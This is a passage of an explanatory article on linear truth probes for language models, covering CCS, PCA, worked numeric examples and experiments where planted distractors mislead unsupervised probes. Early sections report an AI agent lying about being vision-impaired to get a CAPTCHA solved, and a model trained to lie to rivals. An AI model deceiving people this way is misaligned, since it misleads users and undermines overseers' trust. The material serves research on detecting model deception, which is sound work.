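# Truth probes that read something other than truth in language model activations

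## What a truth probe is and what else it might be reading

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement to produce a score meant to show how true the statement is to the model. Most are linear, meaning each uses a single direction in the space of those numbers, with true statements towards one end and false statements towards the other. Researchers disagree about what these probes measure. Some work across many kinds of statement and pick out directions that affect the model's answers. Others track punctuation, the phrasing of a question, or the opinion of somebody mentioned in the prompt.

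Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted simple classifiers to the inner layers of image-recognition networks and found that the image classes were easier to separate in deeper layers. Truth probes for language models followed in 2022 and 2023.

One reason to build truth probes is that training can pull a model's output away from the truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and that a model trained to win high ratings may produce errors its raters cannot detect. Sometimes a model outputs a falsehood even though it has computed the correct answer. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite a case documented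 by OpenAI in which an agent built on GPT-4 told a person that it was a vision-impaired human so that the person would solve a CAPTCHA for it. The agent's written scratchpad revealed the lie. Without a scratchpad, the activations are the obvious place to look. Probes are needed more as tasks get harder, because people can no longer supply reliable answers to train on or check against. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) set out to simulate this situation in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

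### Activations, layers and positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, usually a few dozen. In most current models, each layer adjusts every token's vector based on the tokens before it. The vectors that come out of each layer are the model's activations. A ten-token statement in a 40-layer model produces 400 of these vectors, and whoever builds a probe has to choose which ones to read.

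Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to choose which activations to read. They ran a model on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada and stored the activations. Then they ran it on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, swapped in one stored vector at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Swaps mattered in three places: the name of the city, the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. They interpreted the activations at the end of the statement as holding information about the whole statement, and for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model they read layer 15 at the full stop. When they read the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, so that statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether true or false.

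What a probe measures also depends on the position it reads. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) supply a "Yes" or "No" and read the activations at that word, so their probe classifies an answer the model didn't choose. A probe that reads the position just before the answer captures the model's state when it is about to produce its own.

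### Fitting a probe

A linear probe computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the activation vector, $w$ is the probe's direction and $b$ is a constant. Logistic regression converts this value into a probability and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the true/false labels as closely as possible. The difference-in-means method calculates $w$ directly, by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones.

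The two methods can disagree even on a tiny dataset. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Truth moves an activation 2 to the right, and falsehood moves it 2 to the left. An exclamation mark at the end of the statement moves it 1 right and 1 up, and the lack of one moves it 1 left and 1 down. The last column below shows the same four statements with the effect of the exclamation mark four times as strong.

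| Statement | True? | Exclamation mark? | Weak mark | Strong mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | (3, 1) | (6, 4) |
| B | yes | no | (1, −1) | (−2, −4) |
| C | no | yes | (−1, 1) | (2, 4) |
| D | no | no | (−3, −1) | (−6, −4) |

In both versions, the true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0). The difference in means is (4, 0), which points exactly the way truth moves the activations. Logistic regression gives the direction (1, −1), 45 degrees away, because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the effect of the exclamation mark and leaves a score of 2 for each true statement and −2 for each false one. This direction sorts the statements better than the difference in means does, even though it describes the effect of truth on the activations less accurately.

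Marks and Tegmark make this argument for difference in means, but they correct the direction when scoring new statements of the same kind as the fitting data. They multiply it by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which discounts variation that true and false statements share. They prove that logistic regression finds this corrected direction when there is enough data and both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance.

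Some probes use no labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, looks for a direction that gives confident and opposite scores to two opposite answers to the same question. Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. With the weak exclamation mark, the first component lies about 13 degrees from the truth direction and separates A and B from C and D. With the strong mark, it lies about 41 degrees from the truth direction and accounts for 95% of the variation. It then groups A with C and B with D, which means it is detecting the exclamation mark.

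Truth moved the activations by the same amount both times, but salience changed. A feature's salience is the share of the variation in the activations that it accounts for. A method without labels has little besides salience to pick out a feature, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, conclude from their experiments that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent. Labels protect a probe here only because the exclamation mark appears equally often on true and false statements.

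### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of statements that a probe puts on the correct side of a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold, because it is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. With the strong exclamation mark, the uncorrected difference-in-means direction ranks the statements by their first number, which is 6 and −2 for the true statements and 2 and −6 for the false ones. A threshold at zero classifies two of the four statements correctly, so accuracy is 50%. But three of the four true-false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

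Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe scores nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. The probe has found a feature that separates the two groups almost perfectly, but its scores run in the wrong direction, and reversing their sign would give an AUROC near 1.

The sign of an unsupervised probe is arbitrary, because fitting it does not establish which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues report accuracy for whichever of the two readings scores higher. That accuracy cannot fall below 50%, and it would not reveal a probe that had true and false reversed.

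### When two labels coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows the central difficulty in a simple game. A model's instructions contain a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| ally | 0 | 0 |
| ally | 1 | 1 |
| rival | 0 | 1 |
| rival | 1 | 0 |

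Suppose we train a probe only on the ally rows, as one might with any set of honest examples. The secret bit and the prescribed answer match on every ally row, so training on either label produces the same probe. Even if it scores perfectly on new ally trials, we can't tell which of the two it reads, and more ally data won't help. On the rival rows the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth (the secret bit) and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

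Jayabahu used rewards to train Google's Gemma-2-9B until it gave the false answer on every rival trial in the test. At the last layer, the probe fitted on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on those rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A second probe, fitted on ally and rival trials together, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the secret bit could still be read from them. The first probe behaved like a near-perfect detector of either the prescribed answer or the model's actual answer, which were almost always the same in these runs.

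The ally data used to fit the probes allowed the inversion but did not force it. Jayabahu also trained a Llama and a Mistral model that ended up giving rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and on those models the ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

Jayabahu acknowledges limits to the comparison. The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. A perfect score also does not show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers change.

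### The usual suspects

Ordinary datasets have more than one feature that a probe can read instead of truth. The crudest is surface wording. For example, Canavan and colleagues add stray punctuation to some solutions to maths problems, or change their tense, to test whether a probe sorts the solutions by those changes.

The likelihood of the text is harder to rule out, because true sentences are often more predictable. After the words "The city of Paris is in", the most probable country is France. In Marks and Tegmark's data, the probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model assigned to a statement correlated with the statement's truth at 0.85 for statements about cities and at 0.95 for Spanish-English translations. A probe that read only predictability would look like a good truth probe on either set. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a related effect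 when they rewrote statements with typos, unusual word order or translation into another language. Their probes had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, and the scores fell as the text became less probable. Because they fitted new probes to each altered version, the drop reflects a weaker separation between true and false statements in the activations rather than a probe's failure on data unlike what it was fitted to.

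The wording of the prompt around the statement matters too. Farquhar and colleagues found that an instruction to interpret questions literally changed the accuracy of unsupervised probes on the same questions, even though the correct answers stayed the same.

The remaining two candidates involve other people's opinions. If a prompt mentions that Alice thinks a film review is positive, a probe may pick up whether the proposed answer agrees with Alice. If the prompt instead describes Alice without stating her opinion, a probe may still pick up the answer she would give, which means that the model has inferred a simulated character's view. These two are easy to confuse. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their result with the stated opinion may have a simpler explanation, because the feature may only record whether two words in the prompt match, with both being "positive" or both "negative".

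### Three things a probe might be meant to find

In this literature, "truth" can mean what is factually true, what a speaker or character believes, or what the model itself represents as true. People call the third the model's own belief, though whether such a thing exists is disputed. Suppose a story's narrator, a medieval physician, insists that bleeding a patient cures fever. The claim is false, but the physician believes it. A language model continuing the story must represent enough of his view to write his next line, and it may also represent the claim as false. The model's own belief can also be wrong when no character is involved. If its training text put a small town in the wrong country, the model may represent that falsehood as true.

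Labels in nearly every dataset record whether a statement is true in the world, not whether the model believes it, as Haller and colleagues say of their own labels in a footnote. People who want a lie detector need to detect the model's belief. Marks and Tegmark use simple, uncontroversial statements that their models very likely get right, so that fact and belief should agree. They acknowledge that their data therefore cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". Nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows, a difficulty that Farquhar and colleagues raise against supervised probes. The same difficulty is central to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to find out what a model knows when nobody can check its answers.

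Lampinen and colleagues ran into the ambiguity with a simple prompt. They fitted a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers to basic science questions, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a couple of reversed answers. On new questions, the incorrect answers then scored as more factual than the correct ones. They thought they had plausibly found a direction for the answer the model treats as appropriate, which is ordinarily the factual one. So they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the fitting data, much as Jayabahu added the rival trials. This rules out a direction that simply reverses on opposite day, but not one that tracks a character's view in some other kind of conversation.

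## Contrast-consistent search and the proof that its objective fits any feature

Adding opposite-day questions or rival trials to the fitting data works only if someone knows the right answers. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), from Burns and colleagues, replaces those answers with a rule of logic. "Yes" and "No" cannot both be correct answers to the same question, so a probe that reads truth should score one high and the other low. If many other features also obey this rule, the direction CCS finds may not be truth.

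### From questions to scores

CCS turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For film reviews, the appended answers are "positive" and "negative". The language model processes both texts, and CCS takes one activation vector from each, usually at the last token.

One member of every pair ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and that difference could obscure the difference between true and false. Burns and colleagues therefore normalize the two groups separately, subtracting the average "Yes" vector from each "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from each "No" vector. This removes whatever the vectors in each group have in common. They also rescale the vectors, though they consider that step less essential.

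A linear probe then converts each normalized vector into a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. Call the scores $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. Fitting adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by scoring everything 0.5, so the confidence term on the right adds a penalty unless one of the scores is close to 0.

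| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.9025 | 1.7125 |

To answer a question, CCS averages $p^+$ with $1 - p^-$ and predicts "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. The loss does not determine the sign of the direction, but Burns and colleagues describe a way to choose it without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" then gives a false statement, so whichever group the probe puts it in is the false one. This method works only if the model handles "and" correctly, and they did not use the method in their evaluation.

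### Accuracy in the original experiments

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, covering film and product reviews, topic classification, entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), story completion and general question answering. They used about nine prompts per dataset. For each fit they ran CCS ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

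The main baseline for CCS was zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question and takes whichever answer the model gives the higher probability. Calibrating this baseline meant moving its threshold until half the predictions fell on each side. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and calibrated zero-shot 67.2%, while logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. Those averages leave out the model T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets. CCS accuracy also varied less across prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, about half that of zero-shot.

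The four-point gain varies across models. T5 improved by 12.7 points, DeBERTa and UnifiedQA improved by about 2, and RoBERTa got worse by about 2. Every dataset also had equal numbers of each answer, which somebody couldn't arrange without labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that an imbalance in the fitting data can prevent CCS from finding the truthful direction.

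A further experiment tests more directly whether a probe can recover something the model doesn't output. Burns and colleagues began each prompt with a list of questions and absurd answers, such as that eyes emit beams. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is encouraging, but the prefix had little effect on the other models' outputs. Prefixes with correct answers also had a similar effect, so the odd format, rather than imitation of the false answers, may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy.

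Burns and colleagues also tried DeBERTa on product reviews with the answer placed in the middle of the text, where the model's final output should carry little information about it. CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy, while a version of zero-shot adapted to that setting reached 71.6%. So CCS can find information that is hard to get from the output. This doesn't establish what the information represents, and for that they relied mainly on their claim that few features other than truth are likely to satisfy the consistency rule.

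### Any labelling satisfies the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any feature that divides the questions into two groups, even if a coin toss decides each question's group. In their Theorem 1, the feature $h$ is 1 for questions in one group and 0 for questions in the other, and a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ achieves a perfect score.

- The consistency term is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = [h - h]^2 = 0$.
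- One of the two scores is always 0, so the confidence term is 0 as well.
- The averaged prediction is $[h + (1 - (1 - h))]/2 = h$.

The loss is zero, its minimum, and the probe's answers match the coin tosses. There are $2^{600}$ ways to divide 600 questions, and each gives a loss of zero. A real probe can't output exactly 0 or 1, but it can get as close as we like. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 give a loss of 0.0025 whether the probe gave them because "Yes" is correct or because the prompt contains a particular random word.

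Theorem 2 shows that truth has no advantage among imperfect probes under a slightly corrected loss. The original confidence term rewards only scores near 0, so a constant guess of 0.4 has a loss of 0.20, while a constant guess of 0.6 has a loss of 0.40. Farquhar and colleagues replace that term with the square of the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, so that scores near 1 count equally.

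Any probe can be changed to match any labelling $g$ of the questions. Where the probe's answer matches $g$, its two scores stay the same. Where it doesn't, each score is replaced by one minus that score. For example, if the probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No" but $g$ calls for "No", the new scores are 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.7 for "No".

| | Original scores | Replaced scores |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", "No" | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.7 |
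| Consistency term | $(0.8 - 0.7)^2 = 0.01$ | $(0.2 - 0.3)^2 = 0.01$ |
| Corrected confidence term | $0.2^2 = 0.04$ | $0.2^2 = 0.04$ |
| Averaged prediction | 0.75, so "Yes" | 0.25, so "No" |

This works for any pair of scores. The consistency term equals $(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2$, and replacing both scores only changes the sign of the expression in brackets, so the square stays the same. The corrected confidence term takes the minimum of four numbers, and the replacement only reorders them. The averaged prediction $\tilde p$ becomes $1 - \tilde p$, so the answer flips (a prediction of exactly 0.5 would need a tie-breaking rule). On every question, the new probe therefore has the same loss as the old one, and its answer matches $g$.

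The theorems prove that these probes exist as functions from texts to scores. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open whether a linear probe can compute those functions from a model's activations, and whether training would find them. Which probe CCS finds depends on the prompt, the model and the optimization method. That probe could still track truth, but the theorems show that the loss alone doesn't ensure it.

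Restricting the probe to be linear can also offer less protection than it seems to. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and 600 questions with a single prompt give only 1,200 vectors. With fewer vectors than dimensions, a linear probe can normally give each vector any score we choose. Normalization makes the scores in each half balance around their average, but this rules out little more than putting every question in the same group. Burns and colleagues usually pooled nine prompts, which produces about 10,800 vectors, so a linear probe is no longer guaranteed to fit whatever scores we choose.

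A probe that fits labels assigned by coin toss won't predict the labels of new questions. To generalize, a probe has to read something the model represents systematically, so the serious alternatives to truth are other features already in the activations.

### Why normalization leaves a distractor in place

When Farquhar and colleagues ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, CCS often learned to classify the questions by that word. The loss at first seems to rule this out, because both members of a contrast pair end in the same word and a probe that detected "Banana" would give them similar scores. If both scores were 0.95, the loss would be 1.7125.

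The probe in Theorem 1 instead gives a high score to "Yes" with "Banana" and to "No" with "Shed", and a low score to the other two combinations. This is an exclusive-or, so the score changes if only one of the two words changes and stays the same if both do. The members of a pair then get opposite scores, as the loss requires, and the averaged prediction depends only on the random word.

Normalization doesn't help, because it removes only what the "Yes" vectors share. Suppose each activation has four numbers. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No". The second is 4 for "Banana" and −4 for "Shed". The third, the feature CCS is supposed to find, is 1 if the appended answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The fourth is the exclusive-or of the first two, which is 3 for "Yes" with "Banana" or "No" with "Shed", and −3 otherwise.

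| Correct answer | Random word | "Yes" text | "No" text | Normalized "Yes" minus normalized "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | Banana | (5, 4, 1, 3) | (−5, 4, −1, −3) | (0, 0, 2, 6) |
| yes | Shed | (5, −4, 1, −3) | (−5, −4, −1, 3) | (0, 0, 2, −6) |
| no | Banana | (5, 4, −1, 3) | (−5, 4, 1, −3) | (0, 0, −2, 6) |
| no | Shed | (5, −4, −1, −3) | (−5, −4, 1, 3) | (0, 0, −2, −6) |

The "Yes" vectors average (5, 0, 0, 0), so normalization removes only the appended answer. Subtracting one member of each pair from the other cancels the random word but leaves correctness and the exclusive-or, which have variances of 4 and 36 across the pair differences. The top principal component of those differences is therefore the exclusive-or, which accounts for 90% of the variance and sorts the questions into "Banana" and "Shed" groups.

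CCS also favours the more salient feature. A probe with a weight of 1 on the third number and 0 on the others gives scores of 0.73 and 0.27, for a loss of 0.072. With the same weight on the fourth number instead, the scores are 0.95 and 0.05, for a loss of about 0.002. Larger weights bring both losses towards zero, as Theorem 1 implies, but at any given size of weight the fourth number, which is the more salient feature, has the lower loss.

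This requires the model to represent the exclusive-or in a form that a linear probe can read. The results of Farquhar and colleagues imply that at least one model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, does. They ran PCA on its pair differences, and it sorted the film reviews accurately by the random word. A feature that is the same in both members of a pair cancels in the difference, so the activations must have contained some linearly readable combination of the random word and the appended answer.

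One possible reason is that such combinations are useful. A later layer with access to two yes-no features and their exclusive-or can compute any function of the two features by simple addition. Correctness is such a combination, because it depends on whether the appended answer matches the right answer. A stricter normalization that removed every combination involving the appended answer would therefore also remove correctness.

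### How much work the consistency term does

CCS scores only slightly higher than a method with no consistency term, though it should do clearly better if consistency picked out truth. When Burns and colleagues ran PCA on the pair differences, it averaged 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out that PCA is roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS in those experiments. Relative to the 50% expected from guessing, PCA gains 20.1 points and CCS gains 21.2, so PCA achieves 95% of the improvement. Emmons concluded that the contrast pairs produce most of the performance and the new loss adds little.

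CCS and PCA also tend to give the same answers. Farquhar and colleagues counted how often the two methods agreed on individual questions, and in every case they agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. For example, independent methods with accuracies of 90% and 80% would agree on 74% of questions. I wouldn't put much weight on this alone, because two unrelated methods could exceed the rate expected from independence by failing on the same hard questions.

 

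PCA on pair differences also isn't as innocent of consistency as it looks. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the positions of the two normalized vectors along some direction. Because normalization makes each average zero, the variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s^+ - s^-) = E[(s^+)^2] + E[(s^-)^2] - 2E[s^+ s^-]$$

The squared terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term is positive when the two positions have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. So the similarity between CCS and PCA shows that the CCS loss is mostly unnecessary, but subtracting one member of a pair from the other already introduces some of the structure that the loss favors.

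In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the CCS loss in turn. They fitted probes to Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points on five datasets where CCS works well. Without the consistency term, accuracy stayed within three points of full CCS on four datasets and fell from 87% to 81% on the fifth, a set of film reviews. Without the confidence term, accuracy fell to between 60% and 70%.

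The confidence term is meant to stop the probe from scoring everything 0.5, so Schouten and Bloem tried blocking that solution in other ways. They fixed the length of the probe's direction and removed directions along which the data do not vary at all. Consistency alone still gave only 58% to 77%. Their explanation is that the activations barely vary along many directions, and a probe on any of these scores both members of every pair near 0.5, so the scores add up to about 1 without meaning anything. The confidence term pulls the probe towards high-variation directions. On the film reviews, probes fitted with that term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' claim that salience decides what CCS finds.

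Prominence only partly explains which feature CCS finds. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer, PCA scored between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS typically scored between 92% and 98%. They argue that the right criterion is relative consistency, which means that the sum of the two positions should be close to zero relative to how widely they vary. Methods built on this criterion matched CCS at the full stop and didn't depend on a random starting point. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) also found that a different loss could produce nearly the same probe as CCS. They found tentative evidence that, with other settings, this loss could produce a more accurate probe.

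A better measure of consistency still doesn't single out truth. In the "Banana" example, adding the two members of a pair completely cancels both correctness and the exclusive-or, so both have perfect relative consistency. Schouten and Bloem expect this property of any yes-no feature on which the members of each pair differ.

### Can the rivals be listed?

Collin Burns anticipated part of this problem in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), where he conceded that the experiments did not show that CCS can separate what a model believes from what a human would say. He guessed that models of the time represented only something like the human view. His hope was for later models that know more than people do.

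Burns expected such a model to represent only a small number of truth-like features consistently. Representing whether a statement is true and whether a human would think so might help the model with an arbitrary question, but representing whether Bill Gates would think so probably wouldn't. Researchers could find one of these features, search for another uncorrelated with it, and continue until they had them all. He imagined needing one to three bits of information to choose among the candidates, and thought even ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 of them, would be manageable.

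To choose among the candidate features, Burns proposed testing them on questions that no human can answer. A feature for human opinion should stay near 50% on these questions, while a feature for the model's own view should be close to 0% or 100%. If one candidate instead represents what a deceptive AI system would say, he suggested checking which candidate's activations best predict the deceptive answers, since a system that lies deliberately should represent when it is lying.

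Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested how many candidate directions there are. He ran CCS repeatedly on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to the earlier ones, until he had 20. Average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets pooled, removing the original direction reduced the accuracy of CCS from 92% to 91%. Combinations of the directions often worked as well, so Roger estimated that finding the right one would take 20 or more bits of information.

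Burns replied that many directions don't necessarily mean many features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes can divide them. In an example from the discussion, every true statement is at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate then classifies perfectly, and the coordinates are at right angles to one another, yet they carry the same information. One of Roger's own results supports this reading. When he removed the single direction that joins the average true activation to the average false one, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%.

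The accuracies also imply that the probes mostly agree, since two probes that are right on 92% and 91% of the same questions can disagree on at most 17% of them. But Roger's experiment used ordinary datasets, where the truth and an informed person's opinion nearly always coincide. A probe for truth and a probe for informed opinion would look equivalent on those datasets, so the experiment can't be used to determine how many distinct truth-like features a model has.

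It does give other reasons for caution about what CCS finds. Because the evaluation keeps the better of the two signs, probes with random, unfitted weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, so 50% is a misleading baseline. On new questions, the loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by always outputting 0.4. The fitted probes often scored both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false, even when the averaged answer was right. Burns responded that he cares more about accuracy than loss, but if a probe breaks the consistency rule on new questions, obeying that rule can hardly explain its accuracy there.

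Farquhar and colleagues reject the idea of a short list on conceptual grounds. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities believe, and models can represent a very large number of features. Adding more rules of logic wouldn't necessarily shorten the list. A medieval physician who believes that bleeding cures fever can still reject the claim that it doesn't, and can reason correctly with "and" and "or". Burns's test with unanswerable questions would eliminate characters who are unsure of the answer, but not those who are confident and wrong.

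## Experiments that plant a distractor in the prompt

Nobody knows how many truth-like features a model has, but researchers can add a rival feature to the prompt and test whether an unsupervised probe picks it up. Farquhar and colleagues did this with random words and with the opinions of a fictional character named Alice. Their theorems allow a probe to read something other than truth, and the probes did so in many of their tests.

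### How the tests work

Each experiment compares a default prompt with a modified prompt about the same questions. For each version, Farquhar and colleagues built contrast pairs, collected the activations and fitted a separate set of probes. The probes for the modified prompts were therefore fitted on data that contained the distractor.

The experiments used three models dating from 2020 to 2022: Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL. For Chinchilla-70B, the probes read the activations at layer 30 of 80. Burns and colleagues had already tested T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of it trained further to follow instructions.

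On each model they ran CCS, PCA on the pair differences, and k-means, which finds two centres and assigns each pair difference to the nearer one. Logistic regression with labels served as a ceiling, and a probe with random weights as a floor. The ceiling may be too high, because they measured its accuracy on the data they had fitted it to, where a probe with thousands of weights can do well by memorizing. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues kept the CCS run with the lowest loss.

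*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiments on newer but smaller models, mainly Mistral-7B. It tested its probes on held-out questions, so its supervised scores are a better guide to what a probe could have read.

### Random words

The first experiment uses IMDb film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the appended answers. In the modified version, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the questions and "Shed" to the end of the rest.

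They scored each probe against both the review's sentiment and the random word. They needed the second score to distinguish a probe that reads the word perfectly from one that reads nothing. The word carries no information about the review, so both probes get 50% on sentiment.

On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods scored well on sentiment with the default prompt and fell to 50% with the modified one. With the modified prompt, PCA and k-means classified the questions by the random word. The CCS runs split into two groups. A substantial number of runs produced a probe that identified the word with 100% accuracy, and the others did worse on the word but were also near 50% on sentiment. Keeping the run with the lowest loss probably wouldn't have helped, since a probe for the more salient feature can reach a low loss more easily.

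The activations still contained information about sentiment. Laurito and colleagues found that logistic regression on Mistral-7B's activations classified held-out reviews with 94% accuracy despite the random words, while CCS averaged 53% and PCA 51%. In a plot of Chinchilla's pair differences, the points also grouped visibly by sentiment within the larger groups formed by word.

Results on the other datasets and models were more mixed. BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about a passage, produced roughly the same pattern on Chinchilla, though accuracy was not high even with the default prompt. On DBpedia, where the model picks a text's topic from two choices, the first principal component corresponded to the correct choice and the second to the random word. PCA and k-means mostly found the correct choice, while CCS sometimes found the correct choice and sometimes the random word. T5-FLAN-XXL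 was more resistant to the random words than T5-11B, and Farquhar and colleagues suspect that its instruction training is the reason.

These exceptions fit the explanation that the activations contain both features and the methods find the more salient one, including when that is the correct answer. PCA does this almost by definition, so the results for CCS and k-means are more informative. T5-11B's results on DBpedia show a different kind of failure. The unsupervised probes performed at chance even though logistic regression could solve the task, which suggests that the correct answer was in the activations but not salient enough for the unsupervised probes to find.

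The experiment doesn't measure how often real datasets contain a distractor this strong, and Farquhar and colleagues agree that "Banana" and "Shed" are unlikely to appear in them. It also doesn't test whether these words would mislead a probe fitted on clean prompts, such as one fitted on ordinary reviews and later applied to a review ending in "Banana".

### An opinion stated in the prompt

A character's opinion is a more natural distractor. In the second experiment's prompt, Alice is an expert at judging film reviews, and everyone copies her answers. The prompt then contains a review, Alice's randomly chosen verdict ("positive" or "negative"), and a question asking what "you" think. The contrast pair is the two possible replies.

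On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's verdict accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. This time the CCS runs did not split into two groups. In the plot of the pair differences, the points separated mainly by Alice's verdict, with smaller groups by sentiment on each side.

One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to distract the probes on Chinchilla and T5-11B. For T5-FLAN-XXL, Farquhar and colleagues had to emphasize the opinion with five statements, such as that Alice thinks the review is positive, is sure "you" agree and finds it clearly positive. Even then, its CCS runs were more divided than those of the other two models. On Chinchilla, probes at every layer they tried had the same problem.

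Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only detect whether Alice's word matches the final word of the text. This would be a simpler explanation than that the probes found a representation of what Alice believes. If Alice said "positive", the text ending in "positive" contains a match and the text ending in "negative" doesn't, and the reverse is true if she said "negative". A probe for matching words therefore gives the same answers as a probe for agreement with Alice on every question in the dataset, so no further analysis of these prompts could separate the two. One way to separate them would be to replace her verdict with a paraphrase, for instance that she left the cinema delighted.

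The prompt also makes Alice's opinion more than a distraction. It describes her as an expert, so her verdict is evidence about the review, and it says that everyone copies her, so her verdict is a good prediction of the reply. A model that relied on either statement could represent her answer as the appropriate one. The probe still fails as a detector of the review's sentiment, but the result is weaker evidence that it failed to track what the model represented as correct.

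The effect was also smaller in the follow-up. On Mistral-7B, Laurito and colleagues found that Alice's opinion influenced only a few CCS probes, even though the probes' average accuracy on sentiment was just 56%. Most of these probes failed without learning the planted opinion, so a low score on sentiment isn't enough to show what a probe reads. On the other models they tried, her opinion often distracted the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues reported.

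### An opinion the model has to infer

The third experiment, which uses DBpedia, removes the stated verdict. The prompt begins with three worked examples in which Alice chooses the topic of a short text. In the default version, she answers all three correctly. In the modified version, she is an anti-capitalist who avoids the answer "company", so she gets both examples about companies wrong, and the prompt explains why. A fourth text follows, and Alice's two possible answers to it form the contrast pair.

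Half of the test questions were about companies and half were about the other thirteen topics. A probe that reads the correct topic should do well on both halves, while one that reads Alice's answer should do well on the other topics but score near 0% on companies, for an overall score of about 50%. Because that score wouldn't determine the probe's sign, Farquhar and colleagues chose the sign using only the questions that weren't about companies.

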